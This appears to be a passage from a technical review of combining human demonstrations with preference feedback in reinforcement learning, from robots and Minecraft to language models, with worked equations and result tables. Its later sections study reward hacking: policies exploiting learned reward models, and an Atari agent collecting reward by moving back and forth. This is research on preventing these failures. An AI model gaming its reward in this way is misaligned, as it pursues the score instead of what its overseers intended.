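In Palan and colleagues' simulations, a robot given one demonstration learned as much from 10 comparison questions as it otherwise learned from 30 in a driving task, 35 in a lunar-landing task and 20 in a task where a robot arm reached for a goal. Three demonstrations did worse than one in the reaching task. Good demonstrations are harder to produce there, and several mediocre ones made the robot confident in the wrong reward weights, which the comparisons then had to correct.

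One remedy is a variant of the method that lets the person replace the demonstration. In each question, the person chooses between the original demonstration and two new trajectories, and their favorite replaces the demonstration in the next question. This helped most when the demonstration was poor. In the driving task, the robot learned as much from 10 of these questions as from well over 25 ordinary ones. The approach still depends on the list of features, so it can't learn that the person cares about something the list omits, however many demonstrations or answers they give.

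### A second term in the loss

*Adversarial Imitation Learning with Preferences* (Taranovic, Kupcsik and colleagues, 2023) trains one network on demonstrations and preferences at once. The method builds on adversarial imitation, in which a network called the discriminator learns to distinguish the agent's actions from the demonstrator's, and the policy earns reward for actions that look like the demonstrator's. Training alternates between the discriminator and the policy until the discriminator can no longer distinguish the two sets of actions.

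Fitting the discriminator's output directly to preference labels doesn't work. The output measures how the demonstrator differs from the current policy, so it changes whenever the policy does, and once the policy matches the demonstrator it is the same for every action. A label that one trajectory is better than another should hold whatever the current policy is. Taranovic and colleagues solve this by training a network φ to estimate the logarithm of the ratio between the current policy's probability π and the demonstrator's probability *q* for an action *a* in a situation *s*. For the preferences, they use the reward

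$$r(s,a) = \ln \pi(a\mid s) - \varphi(s,a) \approx \ln q(a\mid s)$$

If the policy chooses an action 20% of the time and the demonstrator chooses it 80% of the time, φ is ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.39, and the reward is −1.61 + 1.39 = −0.22. If the policy later chooses the action 80% of the time too, φ becomes zero, but the reward is still −0.22.

The network's loss is the sum of an imitation term, which trains it to tell the two sets of actions apart, and a preference term. The preference term is zero when the better trajectory has the higher total reward, and otherwise equals the difference between the two totals. The usual Bradley-Terry loss made training unstable, probably because it keeps pushing the two rewards apart even when the trajectories are almost equally good.

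The relative weight of the preference and demonstration terms affects how the agent performs. The review manuscript of *Adversarial Imitation Learning with Preferences* (2023) tests this by multiplying the preference term by factors from 0.1 to 100. At 0.1 the agent performed much as if it had no preferences, and at 100 much as if it had no demonstrations. A designer who combines the losses must therefore judge how far to trust each source, as Ibarz and colleagues had to.

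On six Meta-World tasks, an agent with one expert demonstration and a stream of synthetic preference labels learned faster than agents that had only the labels or that merely started from a cloned policy. Agents that had only the demonstration stalled at a low success rate. In a window-opening task, the researchers also varied the amount of each signal, then repeated the test with demonstrations from half-trained policies that usually failed. With up to nine of these poor demonstrations and no labels, the agent never succeeded more than 30% of the time. With seven of them and one label per 5,000 steps, it succeeded 95% of the time. Preferences can therefore help an agent outperform its demonstrator, at least in a task this simple. With 20 labels per 5,000 steps and no demonstrations, the agent succeeded 98% of the time.

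Gao and colleagues argue that two losses on one network can conflict and destabilise training. Their method, SPW, has only the preference loss and uses the demonstration to decide which steps of a trajectory matter. An ordinary reward model tends to spread the credit for a preferred trajectory evenly, even if a single moment decided the person's choice. SPW measures the distance *d* from each step to the most similar step in the demonstration and gives the step a weight proportional to e^(−*d*/τ), where τ controls how sharply the weights differ. The reward of a trajectory is the weighted sum of its steps' rewards. In a two-step trajectory with τ = 0.7, a step that matches the demonstration exactly gets 73% of the weight, and a step at a distance of 0.7 gets 27%.

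With 200 synthetic labels, SPW beat the pretraining pipelines in all eight tasks. When Gao and colleagues instead imposed the same weights through an added loss term, success in a sweeping task fell from 75% to 37%. The drop fits their argument about conflict, although their main comparisons didn't include Taranovic and colleagues' method. In two tasks with 200 human labels per task, SPW succeeded 56% and 70% of the time. However, a poor demonstration would lead SPW to credit the wrong steps.

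### Extra comparisons

A method can also turn demonstrations into preference labels, as the Atari study did by automatically marking the expert's clips as better than the agent's. Gao and colleagues tested a similar scheme and found its success rate fell in five of the eight tasks when they raised the number of ordinary labels from 100 to 200. They suspect that the generated labels contradicted the ordinary ones. But the agents that used only ordinary labels also did worse with 200 in five tasks, so the cause may be noise.

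Brown and colleagues built their method, LEOPARD, around comparisons of this kind. They treat all feedback as partial orderings, which are statements that some trajectories are better than others, with the remaining pairs left open. A preference label orders two pieces of the agent's behaviour. The demonstrations go above everything the agent has done, and if somebody has ranked them, the ranking joins the same ordering. Failed demonstrations go below. For each trajectory τᵢ in an ordering, the likelihood contains the factor

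$$\frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)} + \sum_{\tau_k < \tau_i} e^{\beta R(\tau_k)}}$$

where *R* is the reward model's total score, β reflects how reliable the feedback is, and the sum runs over every trajectory that the ordering places below τᵢ. This is the probability of picking τᵢ from a set that contains it and everything below it. With only two trajectories, it is the Bradley-Terry formula.

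Take one demonstration *D*, two agent trajectories *A* and *B*, and one label that prefers *A* to *B*. With β = 1, the likelihood is

$$\frac{e^{R_D}}{e^{R_D}+e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}} \times \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}}$$

If the current scores are 2 for *D*, 1 for *A* and 0 for *B*, the factors are 0.67 and 0.73. The loss is minus the logarithm of their product, about 0.72. (LEOPARD adds a term that discourages sudden jumps in reward from one step to the next.) The demonstration factor pushes *A*'s score down with a gradient of 0.24, since *A* is the demonstration's closest rival, and the preference factor pushes it up with a gradient of 0.27. *A* therefore hardly moves, while *D* rises and *B* falls. Brown and colleagues prove that whenever this loss is below ln 2, about 0.69, the scores agree with every piece of feedback. The scores can also agree with all the feedback at a higher loss, as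 they do here at 0.72.

A simpler formula would add up the demonstrations' probabilities, requiring only that some demonstration beat the agent's behaviour. Brown and colleagues show that this is flawed because the demonstration that happens to start with the highest score gets the largest increase. Training therefore reinforces the reward model's initial estimate of which demonstration is best.

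LEOPARD trains on all the feedback in every round, so later rounds can't erase what it learned from the demonstrations. But it also ranks the demonstrations above all of the agent's behaviour, past and future. If the agent outperforms a weak demonstrator, that ranking becomes false, and only the preference labels can counteract it. Brown and colleagues didn't test this case, because their demonstrations came from the best of several agents trained on the true reward.

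LEOPARD outscored both Taranovic and colleagues' method and a pipeline that learns a reward from the demonstrations and then fine-tunes it on preferences. It did so in all four simulated tasks, often by a wide margin. In Half Cheetah, where a two-legged robot has to run, LEOPARD scored 5,650, against 1,540 for the pipeline and 25 for Taranovic and colleagues' method. But LEOPARD also received a ranking of the demonstrations that the other methods couldn't use, and the tested version of Taranovic and colleagues' method lacked its exploratory pretraining and its rule for choosing comparisons. The pipeline was also a weak baseline, since in every task its first stage alone did better than the full pipeline when the whole budget went to demonstrations.

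These tests also did not include the Atari method itself. All three groups cite the Atari study as a model for pipelines that use demonstrations only at the start, but Ibarz and colleagues kept their demonstrations in the replay buffer and the loss throughout training. The newer methods therefore beat a weaker version of the idea, and we don't know how they would compare with the original.

### Dividing a fixed budget

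In the Atari study, the combined agents received demonstrations on top of a full set of labels. They therefore had more information and more human time than agents that learned from labels alone, and could have done better even if the two kinds of feedback were interchangeable. A project planner needs to know whether the next hour is better spent demonstrating or judging. At Ibarz and colleagues' rate of 750 labels an hour, the 84 minutes of demonstrations for Q\*bert would have been enough time for 1,050 more labels. Those labels probably wouldn't have let the preferences-only agent catch up, since doubling its labels from 3,400 hadn't helped, but they might matter in games where adding demonstrations produced smaller gains.

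Brown and colleagues' combined agents had no such advantage, because they got half the full amount of each kind of feedback. For each task, the researchers set the full amounts by finding how many preferences or demonstrations LEOPARD needed to do moderately well with that kind alone. The figures below are mean final true rewards over 16 runs, with standard errors.

| Feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
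|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 4,960 ± 574 | −252 ± 2 | −163 ± 20 | 1,510 ± 491 |
| Demonstrations | 5,020 ± 555 | 580 ± 199 | −34 ± 26 | 3,000 ± 390 |
| Preferences and demonstrations | 5,650 ± 386 | 670 ± 116 | −140 ± 50 | 2,630 ± 322 |
| Demonstrations, good and failed | 2,870 ± 609 | 883 ± 79 | −169 ± 107 | 754 ± 339 |
| All three | 3,640 ± 603 | 514 ± 133 | −120 ± 11 | 1,580 ± 296 |

No mixture did best in every environment, but most of the differences between demonstrations alone and the combination are within the noise. In Half Cheetah the combination scored 630 higher, with a standard error of about 680 on the difference. The clearest difference is in Lunar Lander, where demonstrations alone scored higher by nearly two standard errors. The figures for Cliff Walking, a small grid with a cliff along one edge, are less reliable because the researchers removed outlying runs, including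 3 of the 16 with demonstrations alone. They also write that all three kinds of feedback together did best there, which contradicts their final scores.

The safest reading is that replacing half of the preferences with demonstrations helped a great deal in Cliff Walking and probably in Ant (a walking task for a four-legged robot), but replacing half of the demonstrations with preferences made no reliable difference. This finding is weaker than the Atari claim that both signals together beat either alone.

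However, a fixed budget is fair only if it sets a reasonable number of preferences as equal to one demonstration. Brown and colleagues set that number by how well an agent learned, not by how long a person would take. Even by that standard, the two amounts weren't equivalent, because preferences alone failed completely in Cliff Walking. The simulated demonstrators were also experts.

Palan and colleagues' study with a real robot arm suggests that comparisons help more when the feedback comes from real people rather than a simulated user. Fifteen participants trained the arm to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers had chosen these amounts so that a simulated user would do about equally well with either. The real users, who steered the arm from a keyboard and often struggled, judged the robot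 trained with comparisons to be significantly better at the task. Many of the robots trained on demonstrations alone didn't head for the goal, because they had learned to put avoiding the obstacle above everything else. The participants didn't find the combined method any easier to use, and several complained about the 45 seconds that the robot took to produce each question. The study shows that adding comparisons to people's demonstrations helps, but it doesn't show whether the initial demonstration helped, because nobody trained the arm with comparisons alone.

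## Tests in simulated worlds and on robots

Atari games make it easy to test learning from people, because every game has a score to check the result against. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal*, argue that Atari is also a forgiving test, because in many of the games an agent that doesn't do what the designers intended gets stuck or dies, which reveals much of the goal. Even agents driven only by curiosity, with no reward, tend to score well. Ibarz and colleagues removed part of this help by hiding lost lives and the ends of games from their agents. A harder test uses tasks where many goals are possible, nobody can compute a score, and people judge the result.

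### The Playhouse

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest such test, run in DeepMind's simulated playroom, the Playhouse. The same team had earlier published *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, and its cloned agents could already follow many typed instructions and answer questions about the room. The team set out to improve them with a reward learned from human judgements.

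In each five-minute episode, a person gives instructions or asks questions and the agent responds. Raters later watch the recording from the agent's viewpoint and mark moments of progress or regress. For example, they mark picking up the requested object as progress and wandering into the wrong room as regress. The team collected 5,104,000 marks, about 14 per episode, over 364,690 episodes totaling about 30,000 hours of play. Some episodes show two people working together, and others show a person taking over from a failing agent.

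The Playhouse reward model compares moments within one episode, because two free-form conversations in different rooms are too different to compare the way raters compared clips in the Atari study. A network estimates a utility *U*(*t*) from everything that has happened up to time *t*. If all the marks between *t* and a later moment *t*′ are positive, training treats this as a preference for the later moment, and if they are all negative, for the earlier one. Training ignores pairs with both kinds of mark between them. The Bradley-Terry formula applies as before, with the two utilities in place of the clips' summed rewards. The agent's reward for each step is the change in utility, *U*(*t*+1) − *U*(*t*).

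Suppose the utility is 1.0 just before the agent picks up the right object and 2.5 just after. The predicted probability that a rater prefers the later moment is 82%, and the agent earns a reward of 1.5. If it drops the object and the utility returns to 1.0, it loses 1.5. An episode's rewards add up to the final utility minus the initial one, so picking up and dropping the same object repeatedly adds nothing to the total. This makes it harder to collect reward by going back and forth, as the Atari agent did in Private Eye. It is still possible, because training discounts later rewards by 4% per step, so an early gain outweighs an equal loss that follows it. The utility also depends on the whole history, and a badly fitted network could let it rise gradually with each repetition.

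Training uses the demonstrations at every stage. Both the reward model and the policy start from the cloned agent's parameters, and the reward model trains on the cloning loss alongside the marks. During reinforcement learning, half of each batch consists of human recordings, on which the policy keeps training with the cloning loss. For the other half, the program recreates the room from a recorded episode and replays the person's instructions while the agent acts freely. The replayed person can't react, so the agent can't learn to ask a question and use the answer.

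### What the learned reward added

In one scripted task, the agent has to put one object next to another. Cloning stopped improving the success rate after about 700,000 updates. Adding reinforcement learning roughly doubled it, so longer training can't explain the gain. Network size can't explain it either, because the combined agent had 71 million parameters and beat a clone-only model that Abramson and colleagues trained with 165 million. It did so on the scripted tasks and on 162 difficult scenarios that people judged.

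In live sessions, people judged the combined agent successful 89% of the time. Abramson and colleagues report this as 93% of the human success rate in some parts of their paper and 92% in others. The combined agent also finished faster than the cloned one. The gains were larger for movement than for answering questions. The loss weights may partly explain this, since the cloning term is weighted twice as heavily as the reinforcement learning term for movement but 50 times as heavily for language. However, the two terms have different scales.

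The team also trained an agent with hand-coded rewards for six scripted tasks, again with the cloning loss. It did well on those tasks but poorly on the 162 scenarios, which came from people's own requests. In the Playhouse, then, only the reward learned from human judgements carried over to those requests.

These results show that a learned reward can improve on imitation alone. Abramson and colleagues varied the size of the network, the type of reward model and the source of the instructions, but they report no run without the cloning loss, so we can't tell whether imitation improved on the learned reward alone. Less human effort also went into the larger clone-only model, which received nothing in place of the millions of marks. Spending the same hours on more demonstrations might have narrowed the gap.

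A smaller experiment added a second round of feedback on one task, building towers. The team collected 55,000 episodes with the cloned agent, fitted a reward model to raters' marks and trained a new agent. They then added 66,000 marked episodes from the new agent to the old data and repeated the process. Each round produced a better agent, and the second agent scored higher than people did. However, the second reward model had more than twice as much data, so the gain may have come from the extra labels rather than from labelling newer behaviour.

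The main experiment used a frozen reward model, and people judged the agent more favourably as it trained, so there was no sign of reward hacking. But the cloning loss restrained the policy throughout, and a less restrained policy might have exploited more of the reward model's mistakes. Abramson and colleagues expect a reward model to be useful only near the behaviour it was trained on, and argue that people must keep annotating as training proceeds.

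### The Minecraft contests

The MineRL BASALT contests at NeurIPS 2021 and 2022 tested similar ideas on a much smaller budget. Entrants built agents for four tasks in the video game Minecraft: find a cave, make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, pen up animals in a village, and build a house that suits the village. The organisers supplied human demonstrations but no reward function. Judges watched pairs of videos and chose the agent that did the task better, and a rating system turned their choices into scores.

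In 2021, the team NotYourRL followed the Atari method closely. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team ran short of time and generated all its preference labels automatically. Its program ranked human clips above the agent's, the agent's above random play, and later moments in an episode above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these labels with over 80% accuracy in all four tasks, but training the agent on it produced no visible improvement. The team submitted the imitation-only agent instead and came third.

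A reward model can score well on such labels by recognising human play, without learning what makes a good waterfall. The failure is therefore evidence against relying on automatic labels alone, but it is little evidence about human preferences. The other two leading entries also used no reward learned from judgements. One combined a cloned navigation policy with scripts, and the other used a more elaborate form of imitation. None of the top teams used the ten hours of online human feedback that the rules allowed, so the 2021 contest did not compare cloning with a combination that included human preference labels.

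Two teams tried such a combination in 2022. KAIROS trained a policy to imitate the demonstrations and maximise a reward model fitted to people's comparisons of the agent's videos, keeping a cloning term in the loss. KABasalt planned to pretrain on demonstrations and then learn a reward from preferences. Both won research prizes, which the contest's advisers awarded for promising ideas regardless of rank. The scores below, where higher is better, come from *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023).

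| Entry | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoUp (first) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| voggite (third) | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Plain cloning | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
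| Weaker of two human players | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

The two combined entries did slightly worse than plain cloning on average, but the difference is tiny compared with the gap between any agent and a human player. KAIROS beat the baseline in two of the four tasks. Judges called 44% of comparisons in the animal-pen and house tasks a draw, so small differences there mean little. These results show no detectable benefit from the learned reward.

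The leading teams did better with other methods. GoUp trained image detectors to find caves, animals and flat ground, then wrote scripts for much of the rest, including the moves for building a house. UniTeam's agent searched the demonstrations for the moment most like its current situation and copied what the player did next. Voggite improved the cloning baseline, partly by giving more weight to rare but important actions such as pouring water.

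Learned rewards had little chance in the contest, however. The organisers retrained the finalists' agents on all four tasks together for at most four days on one Tesla K80, a graphics card from 2014, with at most ten hours of human feedback. At the Atari study's rate of 750 labels an hour, ten hours would yield about 1,900 labels per task, compared with up to 6,800 per Atari game. Computing time was an even tighter limit. With one day per task, an agent would have to play about 580 steps a second, 29 times Minecraft's normal speed, to match the 50 million steps of the Atari runs, while the same machine also trained the networks.

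By contrast, entrants had over 600 hours of demonstrations, and the baseline started from VPT, a network that OpenAI had pretrained on Minecraft videos. KABasalt also spent much of its effort on getting VPT to work with existing reinforcement learning software. The 2022 result is good evidence that adding a preference reward doesn't easily improve a strong cloned policy when resources are limited. It doesn't show what the combination would do with the Playhouse's budget.

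### Robots and success classifiers

Random exploration is slow on a real robot and can break things, so robot researchers nearly always begin with demonstrations. Few of them fit a reward to pairwise preferences. In a task such as plugging in a cable, a person can usually tell whether the robot succeeded, so a label of success or failure may be enough.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained robot arms this way using a system called HIL-SERL. For each task, they first trained a classifier to recognise success from camera images, typically with 200 positive and 1,000 negative examples that took about five minutes to collect. Where necessary, they added examples of the classifier's mistakes to its training data. The robot received a reward only when the classifier classified the images as showing success.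 A person then recorded 20 to 30 demonstrations, watched the robot practise and took over with a 3D mouse when it got into trouble.

As in the Atari study, the human demonstrations stay in a buffer, and half of every training batch comes from it. But the policy's loss contains no imitation term, and the policy isn't first trained to copy the demonstrations. It learns from them only through the rewards that the recorded actions lead to.

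Across twelve tasks, such as fitting a timing belt or inserting a memory card, HIL-SERL succeeded 100% of the time and the imitation baseline 49.7%. In ten of the tasks, the baseline learned from about as many demonstrations and corrections as HIL-SERL, which is a fairer comparison than most in this field. In the other two, it learned from 50 or 200 demonstrations without corrections. HIL-SERL was also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per attempt compared with 9.6 for the baseline.

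Luo and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with no human recordings, a test missing from the Playhouse study. The table gives success rates for this and other variants on three tasks.

| Training method | Memory card | Car dashboard | Flipping an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, 200 demonstrations | 12% | 35% | 46% |
| Reward only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward, 200 demonstrations in the buffer | 48% | 0% | 100% |
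| Reward, with a penalty for leaving the demonstrations | 8% | 18% | 72% |
| Reward, adjusting a cloned policy's actions | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| Reward, choosing between a cloned policy and a new one | 75% | 0% | 95% |
| Full HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Neither imitation nor reward worked well alone on these tasks, so they support combining the two more directly than the Playhouse does. Training on reward alone failed in a similar way to Montezuma's Revenge. Penalizing the agent for leaving the demonstrations gave an average of 33%, barely above cloning's 31%. This is similar to Enduro, where the imitation term held the agent back.

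Luo and colleagues attribute their method's advantage to using human data without requiring the policy to stay close to it. The table only partly supports this. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, their system averaged 49%, while the method that chooses between a cloned policy and a new one averaged 57%. In the memory-card and dashboard tasks, much of the advantage must come from the live corrections, which serve the same purpose as the expert's answers in DAgger.

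### Improving large cloned policies

Since 2025, much of this work has started from vision-language-action models, large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output motor commands. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence used a method called RECAP to improve one such model, which they had pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations.

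A person labels each attempt as a success or failure. A fixed, hand-coded rule turns this label into rewards of −1 for every step, 0 for a successful finish and a large negative number for a failure. A second network, the value function, learns to predict the total reward still to come, which for successful attempts is minus the number of steps left.

If the prediction rises from −300 to −280 over ten steps, the robot has made twenty steps' worth of progress in ten, so its actions were ten steps better than expected. The policy then trains by supervised learning on all the recordings, good and bad, with an extra text input that marks each action's advantage as positive or negative. Human corrections are always marked positive. At run time, the input is set to "positive".

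Compared with supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, RECAP more than doubled successful completions per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Its success rate exceeded 90% on every task except the varied laundry. The fine-tuned model had not seen the extra practice, but Amin and colleagues controlled for that in another comparison by giving the recordings RECAP used to a method that imitates good actions more strongly than bad ones. That method folded T-shirts and shorts with reasonable success, but slowly, and struggled to improve on the fine-tuned model.

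RECAP repeats the cycle of practice, human labels and retraining. In one test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where the fine-tuned policy often got it wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no corrections or new demonstrations, it succeeded 97% of the time. In box assembly, however, output per hour fell after the first round and doubled only after the second.

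Several methods from 2026 keep the cloned policy and use reinforcement learning to improve on it. In *HiL-ResRL*, Liu, Mai and colleagues (2026) train a small second policy to adjust the large cloned model's actions while a person guides its exploration. They report an average success rate above 95% after 1.5 hours of practice on real robots. A similar design failed at precise insertion in Luo and colleagues' tests, where it built on a poor cloned policy and had no human guidance.

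*BEE* (2026) describes a method that learns how people correct the large model's proposed actions and how consistent those corrections are. It keeps the new policy close to the predicted correction where people agree and gives the policy more freedom where they vary. The method averaged 91.2% on three real tasks, against 57.5% and 42.1% for two other reinforcement learning methods. These results support its use of corrections, but they don't show how it compares with cloning.

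Demonstrations can also stabilise training directly. The robot system in *Scaling by Diversified Experience for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) looks up expert recordings similar to the robot's latest experience and mixes them into every update, which largely prevented the loss of skills that its developers had often seen in reinforcement learning. *WorldGuide* (2026) keeps the cloning loss on, as in the Playhouse, and minimises

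$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{BC} - 0.1\,\mathbb{E}[r]$$

The reward *r* is higher when a frozen network predicts that the robot's actions will lead to a scene like one in a successful demonstration. This reward is learned, but not from human judgements of the robot's behaviour. The same caution applies to *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), which trains a policy against feedback from a model that predicts what the robot will see. This training raised average success on four real tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. These results show that reinforcement learning can improve a cloned policy, but they are not evidence about rewards fitted to human preferences.

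Better imitation data can sometimes produce gains as large as those from reinforcement learning. *XPACE* (2026) used a learned simulator to generate examples of recovering from mistakes, then fine-tuned a policy on them with no reward. Success at pouring water, measured over 20 trials, rose from 50% to 95%. The experiment didn't separate the effect of the new data from that of the extra training. Even so, when a robot outperforms its original imitation-trained policy after reinforcement learning, part of the gain may come from seeing its own mistakes corrected, which imitation can also provide.

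### Why some cloned policies are hard to improve

Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, explain why a policy that imitates well can still be a poor starting point for reinforcement learning. If cloning gives a useful action zero probability, the policy never tries it, however long it practises, so reinforcement learning can't make it more likely. They prove that in some tasks, with too few demonstrations, this happens at least half the time.

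The remedy is to account for how little a few recordings reveal about the demonstrator. Let *n*(*s*) be the number of times the demonstrator was in situation *s*, *n*(*s*,*a*) the number of times they chose action *a* there, and *A* the number of available actions. Cloning and the alternative, called the posterior policy, give

$$\pi_{BC}(a\mid s)=\frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)}, \qquad \pi_{post}(a\mid s)=\frac{n(s,a)+1}{n(s)+A}$$

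Suppose there are four actions and the demonstrator chose the same one all five times. Cloning gives that action a probability of 100%. The posterior policy gives it 6/9, or 67%, and each of the others 11%. If the demonstrator had made the same choice 500 times, the posterior policy would give it 99.4%. The policy therefore copies the demonstrator more closely, and explores less, as the evidence grows. Adding the same amount of random noise everywhere would also make every action possible, but it would disrupt behaviour even where the demonstrations strongly support one action.

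Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that mixing a small share of the posterior policy into the cloned policy keeps cloning's worst-case performance guarantee and gives every action the demonstrator might take a reasonable chance of being tried. Counting actions doesn't work for robots, whose actions are continuous, so the practical version trains many networks on random resamples of the demonstrations and adds noise to the training actions wherever the networks disagree.

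In 16 simulated kitchen tasks, plain cloning initially succeeded 22.2% of the time and the posterior version 23.5%. The researchers then ran each policy 2,000 times, with success or failure as the only reward, and trained a network to predict which actions lead to success. At each step, the robot sampled several actions and took the one with the highest predicted chance of success. This raised the success rate to 36.3% for plain cloning and 63.4% for the posterior version.

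The pattern was similar on a real robot arm with 10 demonstrations and 100 practice runs per task. For picking up a banana, successes out of 20 trials rose from 2 to 10 with plain cloning and from 4 to 16 with the posterior version. For putting corn in a pot, they rose from 3 to 5 with plain cloning and from 7 to 13 with the posterior version. These numbers are rough because each comes from only 20 trials, and the posterior version started with more successes in both tasks.

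In another experiment, on a simulated lifting task, Wagenmaker and colleagues used one policy to collect the practice data and another to propose actions in the final test. The success rate was 82.7% when the plain clone collected the data and the posterior policy proposed the actions, but only 29.4% when the roles were reversed. These results suggest that the posterior policy helps by providing a wider choice of actions in the test, rather than through better exploration during practice. At least for this way of improving a policy, the clone's main weakness is that it proposes too few alternatives, however good the network that ranks them.

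## Imitation as a restraint on reward hacking in language models

Language models, like robots, start reinforcement learning from a cloned policy. But the reward for text usually comes from a model of people's preferences rather than a check on whether the task succeeded. The policy can exploit that model, so developers also use imitation to limit how far it can do so.

### Where imitation enters

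The standard method dates from InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022. OpenAI first used supervised fine-tuning to train a model to imitate answers that people had written to prompts. This produced the starting policy, π_SFT. OpenAI then fitted a reward model to people's rankings of the model's answers and trained the policy against it. Labellers preferred the resulting answers to those from equally large models that had only the supervised stage. But InstructGPT used the rankings in addition to the written answers, so it doesn't show that people's time is better spent ranking answers than writing them.

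Starting reinforcement learning from a good supervised checkpoint gives some protection against reward hacking. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025), reinforcement learning hardly converged without supervised fine-tuning, because the untuned model received almost only low scores. When training began from the untuned model or an early supervised checkpoint, the reward sometimes rose while the success rate stayed flat or low.

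The KL penalty then uses this policy as its reference. With *x* for the prompt and *y* for an answer, the average penalised score is

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{SFT})$$

and the policy that maximises it is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{SFT}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the supervised policy gives a repetitive answer 1% of the time, and the reward model wrongly scores it 2 points above everything else. With β = 1, the trained policy gives that answer 7% of the time. With β = 0.2, it gives it 99.6% of the time. The penalty therefore contains an error only if β is large enough relative to the error, and according to *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), it also narrows the space that the policy can explore.

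A developer can also keep the supervised loss on during preference training, as Ibarz and colleagues did in Atari:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{pref}(\pi) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\ln\pi(y\mid x)\right]$$

InstructGPT's training objective had a term of this form, but it used ordinary pretraining text instead of demonstrations. OpenAI added it to stop the model from getting worse at standard language tasks.

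A supervised loss is good at preventing a policy from forgetting what people wrote but poor at blocking a rare exploit, because it averages over recorded answers, while the KL penalty averages over answers that the policy produces. If a policy gives a strange answer 1% of the time and the imitator would never give it, the KL divergence is infinite, but the supervised loss rises by only about 0.01. If the demonstrators gave two answers equally often and the policy drops one of them, the KL divergence is only 0.69, but the supervised loss is infinite.

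### Why a learned reward can improve on imitation

These restraints are useful only if the policy can gain something by departing from the imitator. Swamy and colleagues use a maze to illustrate their explanation that judging is easier than producing. A learner can learn the reward by seeing that routes which reach the exit without crossing a wall beat all others, whereas learning a policy directly requires data on the right direction at every point in the maze.

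The researchers tested this explanation on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained one policy directly on a set of comparisons, and another on new summaries ranked by a reward model that had learned from the same comparisons. Both policies used the same training loss, but the win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher with the reward model, and the gap stayed about that large when the researchers used smaller fractions of the data. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the new summaries barely helped, so the benefit doesn't seem to come simply from having more summaries.

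If the explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging an output is no easier than producing it. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. When they limited summaries to two words, the reward model added about one point at most. When they scored summaries by word overlap with a reference summary, it added nothing. This is because a reward model would have to memorise the reference summaries to predict that score, and a model that had memorised them could also write them out.

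These experiments don't directly compare a learned reward with imitation, because both policies learned from comparisons. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, analyse imitation mathematically. A maths problem can have millions of correct written solutions, and any of them earns full marks, but cloning tries to match how often the demonstrator would write each one. If each of 100 questions has ten correct answers, a single rule for what counts as correct is compatible with 1,023¹⁰⁰ different demonstrators, even counting only those who choose evenly among some subset of the correct answers.

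Joshi and colleagues prove that cloning can fail to learn in this setting even when there are few possible rules for correctness. Their alternative algorithm works with the possible rules, and the number of demonstrations it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules. However, it learns to answer only nearly as well as the demonstrator, and outperforming the demonstrator still requires judgements such as comparisons.

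### A supervised loss derived from pessimism

Much of the work on supervised losses in preference training uses Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method from 2023 that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for π\* above. Taking logarithms gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)} + \beta\ln Z(x)$$

so every policy implies a reward for which it would be the best policy. *Z* cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, and the Bradley-Terry loss for a preferred answer *y*⁺ and a rejected answer *y*⁻ becomes

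$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\ln\sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{ref}(y^+)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{ref}(y^-)}\right)$$

with σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, showed that adding a supervised loss to DPO is equivalent to a form of pessimism about the reward. A reward model that fits the labels can still be badly wrong about answers unlike those in the data. They therefore look for the policy that does best against the least favourable reward model that still fits the labels reasonably well:

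$$\max_\pi \min_r\ \left\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - r(x,y_0) - \beta D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{ref})\right] + \mathcal{L}_D(r)\right\}$$

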